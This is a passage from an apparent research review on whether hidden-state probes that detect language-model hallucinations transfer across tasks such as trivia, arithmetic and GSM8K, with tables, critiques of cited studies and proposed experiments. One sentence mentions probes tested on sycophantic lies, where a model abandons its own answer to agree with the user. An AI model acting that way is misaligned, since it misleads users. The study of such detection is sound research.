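| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A detector trained on trivia again does better on arithmetic than on trivia itself, and much worse on GSM8K. Its probabilities transfer less well than its ranking of answers. On arithmetic, where the AUROC was already high, training on the other tasks lowers the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042.

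Training on four tasks raises the GSM8K score from 0.624 to 0.752. This could be because the data is more varied, because there is more of it, or because it includes arithmetic. The arithmetic means that the training data includes some mathematics, even though GSM8K is held out. Training on only trivia, LAMBADA and Python, with the total number of examples fixed, would separate these causes.

In these experiments the model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues required an immediate answer. Transfer from trivia was weak in both cases, though the models and methods differ too much to compare the scores closely.

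P(IK) rose when Kadavath and colleagues added part of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem, and longer hints generally raised it further. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than correct ones, although they still misled the model to some extent. Hints taken from a different problem lowered the score. The model trained on all four tasks gave more consistent scores than the one trained only on trivia.

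### Probes trained on mathematics

A probe trained on mathematics can predict mathematical errors before the model starts writing. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on hidden states from the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 over GSM8K, MATH and AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. A classifier that used only the words in the question scored 0.64. The researchers did not test transfer between domains.

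Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025) tested transfer with probes that read the hidden state after an answer has appeared. They studied reasoning models, which write long solutions and often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. They split each solution where the model changed course, at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each intermediate answer was correct. The probe predicted that judgement from the last hidden state of each part. The table gives AUROCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. KnowLogic consists of multiple-choice logic questions.

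| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | **0.82** | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | **0.84** | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | **0.67** |

Transfer between GSM8K and MATH costs almost nothing. AIME is less certain, because its test set has only 30 problems.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes do not transfer reliably between logic and mathematics, which seems too pessimistic about how well they rank answers. The KnowLogic probe scores 0.05 lower on GSM8K and 0.10 lower on MATH than probes trained on those datasets. The GSM8K probe scores 0.11 lower on AIME than a probe trained on AIME, even though both datasets are mathematical. Scores on KnowLogic are low partly because the dataset is hard, as even the probe trained on it reaches only 0.67. Calibration worsens more than ranking. On GSM8K, the typical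 gap between predicted and actual rates of correct answers is 0.05 for the GSM8K probe and 0.17 for the KnowLogic probe.

Part of this transfer may come from recognising hard problems, as with the probe that Bulut reconstructed. The GSM8K test set contains 11,228 intermediate answers to 1,317 problems, so most pairs of a right and a wrong answer come from different problems.

#### Arithmetic among other kinds of reasoning

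*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) covers 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic, language and commonsense knowledge, and arithmetic again differs from the others. Mehrafarin and Konstas had the model write out its reasoning and stored the hidden states. They then inserted each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled the state by whether that answer was correct.

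Probes trained to predict this label on Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUROC of 0.84 on their own task. Averages for transfer among the non-arithmetic types of reasoning ranged from 0.62 to 0.75. The averages were 0.55 to 0.60 for transfer from arithmetic to the other types and 0.55 to 0.63 in the opposite direction. This is consistent with the low scores Zhang and colleagues found for transfer from mathematics to logic. These results are only indirect evidence about hallucination detectors, because a state can lead to the right answer in the second run even if the original reasoning ended in a wrong one.

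Some of what a probe learns from mathematics transfers to other subjects. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trained probes on GSM8K to identify which step of a solution a hidden state belongs to. At the best layer, their accuracy was above 0.85 for every step, both on harder mathematics and on MMLU, which covers many subjects. The model's hidden states evidently encode progress through a solution in a similar way across subjects, even if they do not encode correctness in a similar way.

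### Possible reasons for the failure

#### Errors arise during the calculation

A probe applied at the end of the question can't detect a mistake the model hasn't made yet. Readings taken later contain more information. Zhang and colleagues' probe predicted the next intermediate answer with 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through the reasoning that led to it, 69% halfway through and 79% at its best.

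In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit addition problems and trained probes on its hidden state at the equals sign to predict whether the first digit of the answer would be right. The probes were over 90% accurate on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on the steps of GSM8K problems that need only addition, nearly as good as probes trained on those steps.

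But timing can't be the main reason for the failure that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found. Their GSM8K prompt requires a boxed number immediately, so only a few formatting tokens separate the hidden state from the answer. Probes trained on mathematics also predict errors from equally early states. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) similarly found that predictions of mathematical errors are almost as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at any later point.

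A probe that reads the whole solution can still miss errors. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, restarted a model's solutions from many intermediate points to find where the model could no longer reach the correct answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their probe missed 81% of the wrong solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable and 47% of those that the model could still have rescued. Its overall AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier using only text features, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking.

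A direct test would train probes on trivia, then sample ten written solutions to each GSM8K problem and score them at the end of the question, after each step and after the answer. It should compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem. These solutions share a hidden state at the end of the question, so the AUROC there has to be 0.5. If timing is the obstacle to transfer, the trivia-trained probe should improve at later positions. If only a probe trained on GSM8K improves, the obstacle is something else.

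#### The answer is in a different place

A short trivia answer often ends with the requested name, while a worked solution may end with a unit or a full stop, so a detector that reads the last token gets a different kind of hidden state. This difference could hurt detectors such as SAPLMA when they are trained on MATH. It can't explain why the trivia probe fails on GSM8K, because that probe reads the end of the question in both datasets.

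Sun and colleagues achieved transfer by probing at the equals sign, which shows that a probe can transfer when the position is consistent. However, both of their tasks were additions in nearly the same notation. Orgad and colleagues also probed at a consistent position, the exact answer tokens, but their probes transferred poorly between tasks that need different skills.

A researcher could isolate the effect of position by having the model end both trivia and mathematics answers with a line such as "Final answer: 72" and reading the last token of that final answer. If position is the problem, detectors should transfer much better this way than with the last token of an unrestricted answer.

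#### Long reasoning weakens the signal

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025), asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations but also made detectors less effective. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe reading the end of the prompt also does worse when the model then reasons for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one.

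Those two figures may be unreliable. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe them as averages that include the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The model solves 28 of these at the high setting, so a third of the 0.64 may depend on two wrong answers. The decline also appeared in a separate test on 2,975 competition problems, where the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

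It is also unclear whether the signal disappears or only changes form. At the high setting, a small neural network scored 0.76 and the linear probe scored 0.64, which suggests that the information was still present but no longer linearly separable. But on the competition problems, the network did much worse than the linear probe.

Longer reasoning could weaken some detectors, but it can't have caused the near-chance results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose models wrote no reasoning. A researcher could test this using only trivia questions, by having the model answer each one immediately, after 50 words of reasoning and after 500. The test should use only questions the model gets right in all three versions or wrong in all three, so that the labels don't change. If length weakens the signal, a probe trained on the immediate answers should do steadily worse as the reasoning gets longer.

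#### Knowing a fact differs from carrying out steps

The remaining explanation is that a trivia probe measures how familiar a question is to the model, which matters less when the model has to work out the answer. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest probe scores included those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. "What is 5 plus 2?" is probably just as familiar. A word problem about clips or marbles is familiar too, but its familiarity is a poor guide to whether the model will combine the numbers correctly.

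*Masked by Consensus* (2026) supports this explanation by comparing how well probes predict a model's errors from its own hidden states and from another model's. On factual questions, the model's own states give better predictions. They give no consistent advantage in mathematics, and on GSM1K, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, the other model's states usually work better. Models have learned partly different facts, but the difficulty of a word problem can be estimated from any capable model's states. Reducing each question to its names and nouns preserved much of the predictive signal for factual questions and MATH, but not for GSM1K. Familiar concepts may therefore help predict errors in some kinds of mathematics.

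*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) mapped how a model's internal features influence one another during each reasoning step and found that the patterns behind errors depend strongly on the type of task. *When the Wrong Key Wins* distinguishes errors caused by missing knowledge, false knowledge, distracting context and unstable inference, and argues that each needs a different detector. Trivia and mathematics datasets probably contain these errors in very different proportions.

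However, the separation can't be complete, because Zhang and colleagues' logic probe worked fairly well on mathematics and SpikeScore stayed well above chance on MATH after training on CoQA.

Existing datasets make it hard to tell whether the obstacle to transfer is mathematics or the number of steps, because most of their factual questions need one step and most of their word problems need several. A better test would use four groups of questions with similar error rates: one fact, several linked facts, one calculation and several linked calculations. "Who was born first, the author of *Emma* or the author of *Dracula*?" belongs in the second group, since it takes several facts but no arithmetic. A probe trained only on single facts should fail on both linked groups if the number of steps is the obstacle, and on both calculation groups if mathematics is. The results on simple arithmetic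 already make failure on both calculation groups less likely.

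## Training on several datasets and the search for a shared direction

A probe trained on trivia may fail on mathematics because the two share no signal in the hidden states, or because they share one but training on trivia alone did not favor it over other signals. Training on several datasets at once can help distinguish these explanations. Two studies that did this reached different conclusions, although their results conflict less than the conclusions do. Azizian and colleagues trained on seven datasets and concluded that each task has its own correctness direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on 41 and concluded that a universal direction may exist.

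### What a single hyperplane predicts

The hypothesis is that one set of weights θ and one constant *b* work on every task. If *h* is the hidden state of an answer to any question, then

$$\theta^\top h+b>0\ \text{ for a hallucinated answer and }\ \theta^\top h+b<0\ \text{ for a correct one},$$

with few enough exceptions for the probe to be useful. A weaker version keeps the direction θ but lets *b*, and so the cut-off, differ between datasets. An AUROC computed for each dataset separately tests only the weaker version. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off tests the stronger one.

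Both versions of the hypothesis require only that a shared direction exists, and a probe trained on one dataset may not find it. For example, one entry of the hidden state might track correctness on every dataset, while another tracks it more sharply but only on trivia. A probe trained on trivia would then rely mainly on the second entry and transfer badly. Poor transfer from a single dataset is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, and so are large angles between probes. The cosines would all be close to 1 if every probe found the shared direction, but probes that rely on cues specific to one dataset can point in different directions even when a shared direction exists.

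Training on a mixture of datasets is a better way to test for a shared direction. When the training data includes trivia, reading and mathematics, the trivia-only entry helps only with the trivia, so the probe should give more weight to the shared entry. It should then work on a dataset it has never seen. Success on the training datasets is not enough to show that the probe has found a shared direction, because a probe with thousands of weights can combine a separate cue for each dataset.

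Training on a mixture of datasets can stop a probe from relying on a cue that works in only one of them. Marks and Tegmark have one dataset of statements that a number is larger than another, and one of statements that a number is smaller. A larger first number predicts truth in the first dataset and falsehood in the second. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published results with those of a classifier that sees only the wording. Mass-mean probes trained on "larger than" alone classified 7% of the "smaller than" statements correctly for Llama-2-13B and 55% for Llama-2-70B. When trained on both datasets, the probes for both models reached 97% on statements about Spanish–English translation, where the wording classifier got 49%. So some signal carries over between very different topics, at least for short statements that the model did not write.

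### Separate directions for seven datasets

Azizian and colleagues used seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, SVAMP and GSM8K. Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, and a language model graded the answers. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the answering model's activations and tested it on all seven. They chose the penalty strength by cross-validation on the training data. The activations came from either the stop token that ends the answer or the token before it, at either the last layer or three quarters of the way through the model. All these combinations gave similar results. The figures below come from Qwen's last layer at the stop token.

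Detectors trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts, transferred well to the other two. Transfer between these three datasets and BioASQ or the two mathematical datasets was weaker. The result for BioASQ is surprising, since its questions are also factual and Cavus and colleagues found that a classifier trained on TriviaQA neurons worked well on it. Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model always or never got right, which may explain part of the difference.

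The angles between the probes followed a similar pattern. The cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7, but for most pairs it was below 0.5. Across all pairs, the cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, measured as the difference in AUROC between the transferred probe and one trained on the target dataset. Azizian and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the angle.

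Sparse probes, trained with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, performed as well as the ordinary ones. The sparse probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of their non-zero entries, but most pairs shared less than 15%. The hidden states were also plotted with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. Most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was much less visible than the difference between tasks.

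### Why the angles are weak evidence

Azizian and colleagues call probes with a cosine below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Qwen's hidden states have 3,584 entries, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size has a standard deviation of about 0.017. A cosine of 0.3 would be 18 times that. (Random directions are only a rough yardstick, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. A better one would be the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset.)

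Two probes can also use nearly the same signal when the cosine between their weights is low. Suppose two entries of the hidden state have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95. If one probe uses only the first entry and the other only the second, the cosine between their weights is 0, but they rank answers almost identically.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, avoid this problem with a cosine that takes correlations into account:

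$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the target dataset. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on that dataset, and in the example it equals 0.95. Ying and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, mostly using short true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Between definitions and empirical facts, the ordinary cosine was close to zero even though the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.99.

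The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because, if the target's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also rank the answers well. Computing the weighted cosine also requires the target's own probe, and therefore target labels, so it can only explain transfer afterwards. It does show, however, that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence about whether two probes share a signal.

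The correlation of 0.59 accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues calculated its *p*-value of 0.00004 as if the 42 combinations of source and target were independent, but they come from just seven datasets, and each cosine appears twice because it is the same in both directions. The correlation also doesn't establish what causes good transfer. Two datasets with the same answer format might produce similar probes and good transfer because both probes respond to the format. Changing the penalty would alter the angle between two probes without changing the datasets, so it could show whether transfer changes with the angle.

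The sparse probes add little to this because, as with the hallucination neurons, two probes can respond to much the same signal even if they have no entries in common.

Clusters by task are also compatible with a shared direction. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) studied the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers in three models. This difference accounted for less than 3% of the total variance but gave an AUROC of 0.834 on its own. Every task could share a direction like this without it being visible on a map dominated by the differences between tasks. Separate clusters are more of a problem for the strong version of the hypothesis, because each cluster may need its own cut-off.

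None of these objections removes the poor transfer itself. Probes trained on general facts did badly on mathematics, whatever the angle between them.

### Experiments with mixtures

Azizian and colleagues next trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, using each dataset in turn as the target. On all seven targets, the AUROC was substantially lower than that of a probe trained on the target itself. This was true even for SVAMP, where the training data included GSM8K and the probe had therefore seen other mathematical answers. These results are their best evidence against a shared direction, but six datasets may be too few to make local cues useless, especially when three of the seven are so alike.

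They also checked whether the target's direction could be built from the other six. They restricted the weights to

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha_1\theta_1+\dots+\alpha_6\theta_6,$$

where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_6$ are the probes trained on the other datasets, and used labelled target answers to choose the six coefficients and the constant. The combination did worse than the target's own probe, and they conclude that the target's direction lies outside the space spanned by the others.

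The target dataset's direction is almost bound to lie at least partly outside the span of the other six. Six directions span a tiny part of a space with 3,584 dimensions, and a random direction would have only about 0.2% of its squared length in that part. Even if all seven datasets shared a signal, sampling noise in the fitted weights would push the target's direction outside the span. A better test would compare combinations of the six real probes with combinations of six random directions, or of six probes trained on shuffled labels. If the real probes did much better, they would contain information useful for the target, even if they missed part of its signal.

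#### What adding probes together shows

In a third experiment, Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, including the target. It performed about as well as a probe made by summing the weights of the seven separate probes, and both were only slightly worse than a probe trained on the target alone. Azizian and colleagues argue that the directions of the seven separate probes must be roughly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would have interfered with one another in the sum.

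This reasoning seems to be backwards. If the seven probes were identical, their sum would rank answers exactly as each of them does. For example, if each probe separates right and wrong answers on its own dataset by two standard deviations, its AUROC there is 0.92, and the sum of seven identical probes also has an AUROC of 0.92. If the seven instead carry unrelated signals of equal variance, six of them add only noise on any given dataset. The separation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{7}$, to 0.76 standard deviations, and the AUROC falls to 0.70.

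Destructive interference requires directions that oppose each other, so the small loss that Azizian and colleagues found fits partly shared directions at least as well as separate ones. Separate directions could also explain the small loss if the other probes' scores hardly vary within the target dataset, because those scores would then add little noise. Measuring that variation would show which explanation is right.

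A similar doubt applies to the joint probe of Ying and colleagues. Their single-domain probes transferred well among the five kinds of statement but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. They take this as proof that general directions exist, but every test domain was also in the training data, so the joint direction could be a sum of domain-specific ones, as they acknowledge.

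Their evidence for domain-specific directions is stronger. After removing the directions that worked across domains, they still found others that separated true from false in one domain but were close to chance in the rest. They also added directions to the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for the right answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it. A direction that is useful for detection may therefore play no part in how the model arrives at a correct answer.

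#### More flexible probes and cautious cut-offs

A single hyperplane might fail because it is too simple. Azizian and colleagues tested this with a network containing 16 smaller networks and a gate that routes each hidden state among them. Trained on six datasets, it did no better on the seventh than a linear probe trained on the same six. Even when they chose its settings using labels from the seventh dataset, which should have given it an unfair advantage, it did worse than a probe trained on that dataset, so the extra flexibility evidently did not make up for the missing training data.

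They then asked whether a cautious cut-off could make a transferred probe safe to use. Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration answers to set the cut-off so that at most a chosen share of wrong answers, here 30%, passes as correct. The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the calibration answers, an assumption that fails on a new task.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, mean |
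|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-off | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction keeps the error rate within the limit on average, but the rate can far exceed it on individual tasks. The version designed for several tasks keeps the error rate low by rejecting about three quarters of the correct answers.

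### Forty-one training datasets

Liu and colleagues assembled 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. They trained on up to 800 examples from each of 41 datasets, which covered 14 types, and tested on eight datasets from the other three: short factual questions, summaries and choosing how a text should continue. They gave the model questions with right or wrong answers already attached, instead of having it write its own, and read its activations at the last token. The wrong answers were incorrect options from multiple-choice datasets, altered labels, or false answers written mostly by GPT-4.

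Liu and colleagues built their probe on the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than on the hidden state of a single layer. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and each outputs 128 numbers. The researchers trained a preliminary probe on every head, kept the best one or two heads for each training dataset, and joined the outputs of those heads into one vector. The final probe was a logistic regression or a mass-mean probe on that vector. In a separate comparison, probes on the outputs of whole layers were at least 3 percentage points less accurate.

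The table gives the average accuracy on the eight test datasets, where guessing gets 50%.

| Method | Test task types absent from training | Test dataset included in training |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Model judges the answer in words | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.7% | 85.2% |

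Both probes beat the two baselines on unfamiliar types of task. For Mistral-7B, the mass-mean probe reached 77.1%, compared with 64.3% for the better baseline. For Llama-2-13B, it led by only 1.2 points.

The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. A logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was 82.3% accurate on that dataset but 54.4% accurate on the eight test datasets. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more types of task. The improvement probably did not come just from having more examples, because ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

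*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports even worse transfer when probes were trained on TruthfulQA alone. For most models, their AUROC on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, was between 0.18 and 0.33, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Ranking answers backwards like this suggests that the probes relied on a cue specific to TruthfulQA rather than a direction shared by both datasets.

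#### How unfamiliar the test tasks were

The training data included versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions in which GPT-4 had rewritten the short answers as full sentences. The short-answer versions then served as tests of an unseen type of task, so a probe could have benefited from having seen similar trivia with longer answers. This can't explain the mass-mean probe's 82.6% on the science questions of SciQ or its 73.1% on choosing the end of a story.

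GPT-4's writing style could be another shared cue, because in several of the training and test datasets the right answers came from the original dataset and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. Logistic regression scored 64% on the XSum summaries when its training data contained no summaries, and 90% when it included examples from XSum. Some of that increase may come from learning to tell GPT-4's summaries from the originals.

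The probability baseline is probably too weak as well. Liu and colleagues took its cut-off from a different type of task. When both the cut-off and the example questions in the prompt came from SciQ, its accuracy on SciQ rose from 68% to 85%, and it beat both probes. AUROC would show how much of the baseline's weakness comes from the cut-off and how much from the way it ranks answers.

### Can both results be right?

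The disagreement looks larger than it is because the papers use different metrics. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 69% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, and 79% to about 0.87. Liu and colleagues' logistic regression therefore also loses roughly 0.11 in AUROC when the target's type of task is missing from training. The same probe can beat the baselines, as Liu and colleagues stress, and still fall short of a probe trained on the target, as Azizian and colleagues stress.

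The loss may be larger than the table suggests, because the second column comes from a probe trained on all 49 datasets, including the target. A probe trained on the target alone might do better. The mass-mean probe gains little from including the target because one dataset in 49 can hardly change the average.

The test tasks differ too. Azizian and colleagues found good transfer among general factual questions, but the biology and mathematics datasets were isolated. Some of Liu and colleagues' successes were also on general factual questions. They trained on simple arithmetic but did not test on any mathematics, so their 70% result is no evidence that the direction works on word problems.

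#### Supplied answers and the model's own

The most important difference is probably who wrote the answers. Recognising that a supplied answer is false is a different problem from recognising that the model has just made a mistake. The model may know the right answer and notice that a supplied one conflicts with it, but when the mistake is its own, it may have already given the best answer it had.

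Lee and colleagues tested this directly on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B. A probe trained and tested on supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943. The mean-shift direction from the supplied answers, applied to 817 answers the model wrote itself, had an AUROC of 0.477, which is about chance. The cosine between the directions for the two kinds of answer was −0.095. This was a small pilot with one model and one dataset, but it gives strong reason not to treat Liu and colleagues' hyperplane as a hallucination detector for the model's own answers.

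Supplied answers don't guarantee a shared direction either. Across TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.12 between the mean-shift directions. These are mass-mean directions, so the angle between them does matter. Each direction separated the two classes in its own dataset by 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations. On another dataset, with a cosine of 0.12 and the same spread of scores, the separation would fall to about 0.17 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.55. Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. With only three datasets, their result doesn't rule out a weaker common component that training on dozens would bring out.

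The answer may also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes between three datasets without refitting them. In accuracy, the Llama probe beat always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on and by 15.2 points after transfer. The Gemma and Qwen probes, on average, lost their whole advantage over this baseline after transfer. However, Azizian and colleagues found poor transfer in a Llama model too, so the choice of model can't fully explain the conflict.

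An experiment could decide between the two views by training on the model's own answers to dozens of datasets, adding one type of task at a time. It would leave all mathematics out of the training data, test on SVAMP and GSM8K separately, and compare the detector's AUROC with that of perplexity and of a probe trained on the target dataset. If the hypothesis is right, the scores on mathematics should rise as the training data becomes more varied.

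### Adding the model's judgement of its own answer

Mi and colleagues did use the model's own answers in their leave-one-dataset-out tests on four datasets. Their method, LaaB (Logical Consistency as a Bridge), adds a second source of evidence during training. After the model answers a question, they ask it to judge, yes or no, whether the answer reflects the facts. This judgement can also be wrong, so a second detector uses the model's internal states during the judgement to predict whether the judgement is correct.

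The two predictions are logically linked. If the model judges its answer correct, the answer is correct exactly when that judgement is right, and if it judges the answer wrong, the answer is correct exactly when that judgement is wrong. For example, if the model rejects its own answer and the second detector gives that rejection a 90% chance of being right, the answer should have a 90% chance of being hallucinated. During training, LaaB penalises the two detectors for disagreeing, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The disagreement penalty is larger for the detector that gives the true label less probability, so that the weaker detector does not make the stronger one worse. Only the first detector runs after training, so the model no longer has to judge its answers.

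The table shows macro F1, in percent, for SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector and training data | TriviaQA | MMLU | NQ-Open | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, trained on the target | 77.1 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| SAPLMA, target held out | 73.9 | 56.2 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| SAPLMA with LaaB, target held out | 78.2 | 59.3 | 68.3 | 70.3 |

LaaB adds between 2.6 and 4.3 points when the target dataset is held out. The average gain is 3.2 points, compared with only 1.3 when the detector trains on the target. Mi and colleagues suggest that the two detectors are unlikely to agree on cues specific to one dataset, so the penalty favours evidence that transfers. The larger gain on held-out datasets fits this explanation. But when they also applied LaaB to a detector based on token probabilities and one based on attention, and tested each on four held-out datasets, two of the eight scores fell by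 about 1.5 points each.

When trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, SAPLMA still did worse than SelfCheckGPT, which needs no training. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers sampled from the same model. It scored 76.3, 59.8, 69.8 and 74.4 on the four datasets, beating SAPLMA on all of them and the version with LaaB on all except TriviaQA. The comparison somewhat favours SelfCheckGPT, because Mi and colleagues chose its cut-off using labelled answers from the target dataset.

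MMLU was by far the hardest target. Random guessing would score about 49, so SAPLMA's held-out score of 56.2 is a small improvement. MMLU was also the only multiple-choice dataset of the four, which is consistent with the poor transfer between open and multiple-choice questions found elsewhere. Its 57 subjects include some mathematics, but Mi and colleagues report a single score for all of them and do not hold out a dataset of mathematical problems. Their results therefore don't show whether LaaB would help a detector trained on factual questions find errors in GSM8K or MATH.

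## Dataset features that pass for a hallucination signal

A detector can score well by using a feature that correlates with errors in one dataset but has nothing to do with whether an answer is true. Researchers have found detectors relying on the task an answer belongs to, the overall level of a score, the wording of a statement, the length of an answer and the difficulty of a question. Each of these shortcuts needs a different control, and most of the controls take little effort.

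### Task identity

RAGTruth contains 17,790 answers from six language models to 2,965 prompts, with the hallucinations marked by people. Each prompt supplies source material, and the model has to answer an everyday question from it, summarise a news story, or describe a business from JSON data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues asked why detectors do well on this benchmark.

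Dubanowska and colleagues mainly studied ReDeEP, the leading method at the time, and compared it with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. ReDeEP combines two measurements: how much attention the model pays to the source material, and how much its feed-forward layers change the hidden states, which ReDeEP's designers treat as a sign that the model is relying on memory. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

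| | Business descriptions | Question answering | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 52% | 46% | – |
| AUROC of ReDeEP | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.733 |
| AUROC of the task-type rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.712 |

ReDeEP does better on the mixture than on any of its parts, which is the pooling effect derived earlier. On the mixture, a second version of ReDeEP scores 0.746, a semantic entropy probe 0.714 and SAPLMA 0.704, so the rule roughly matches all of these detectors without using the answers. On Llama-2-13B, where 95% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, the rule scores 0.809 and the two versions of ReDeEP score 0.818 and 0.824.

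The 0.712 follows from the error rates in the test set, which are somewhat lower than those in the table. Detectors that flagged every test answer were right about 82% of the descriptions, 35% of the question-answering responses and 34% of the summaries. That fits 150 answers per task with 123, 52 and 51 hallucinations. The rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct answers (12.1%). For a yes-or-no rule,

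$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+0.544-0.121}{2}=0.712 .$$

A detector that reads hidden states could easily follow the same rule. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise the JSON task from the last layer's hidden state at the last token, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0. This shows only that the information is available to a detector. ReDeEP's drop within each task is better evidence that its overall score depends on that information.

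Detectors trained on RAGTruth fell to about chance when tested on SQuAD. Logistic regression scored 0.514, a random forest 0.503 and SAPLMA 0.552, whereas a logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.686. ReDeEP scored 0.516, but it did no better with settings tuned on SQuAD, so poor transfer does not explain its low score. The settings did matter on Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied text, where ReDeEP with Llama-3-8B scored 0.622 using settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 using those from RAGTruth. A method without trained weights, such as ReDeEP, can therefore still depend on its source dataset.

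Dubanowska and colleagues ask researchers to define hallucination rigorously before building a detector, and then give five guidelines:

- Compare the detector with naive rules based on features of the training set.
- Compare it with simple linear probes.
- Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it is unsupervised.
- Check that the supposed truth signal obeys logic, for example that it reverses when a statement is negated.
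- Try to have it point to the incorrect part of the answer. RAGTruth makes this possible because the annotators marked the exact words.

Any detector trained on trivia and mathematics together can learn the same shortcut. If a model fails on 25% of the trivia questions and 60% of the mathematics problems, a probe can reduce its training loss just by recognising mathematics. Equalising the error rates across the training datasets prevents this, and computing AUROC separately for each test dataset shows whether the probe can distinguish correct from incorrect answers within that dataset.

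### Shifts in the level of the scores

As the pooling examples showed, a detector that works within each subject can fail on a mixture if its scores sit at different levels. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found this with three training-free scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of them, the hidden score, is

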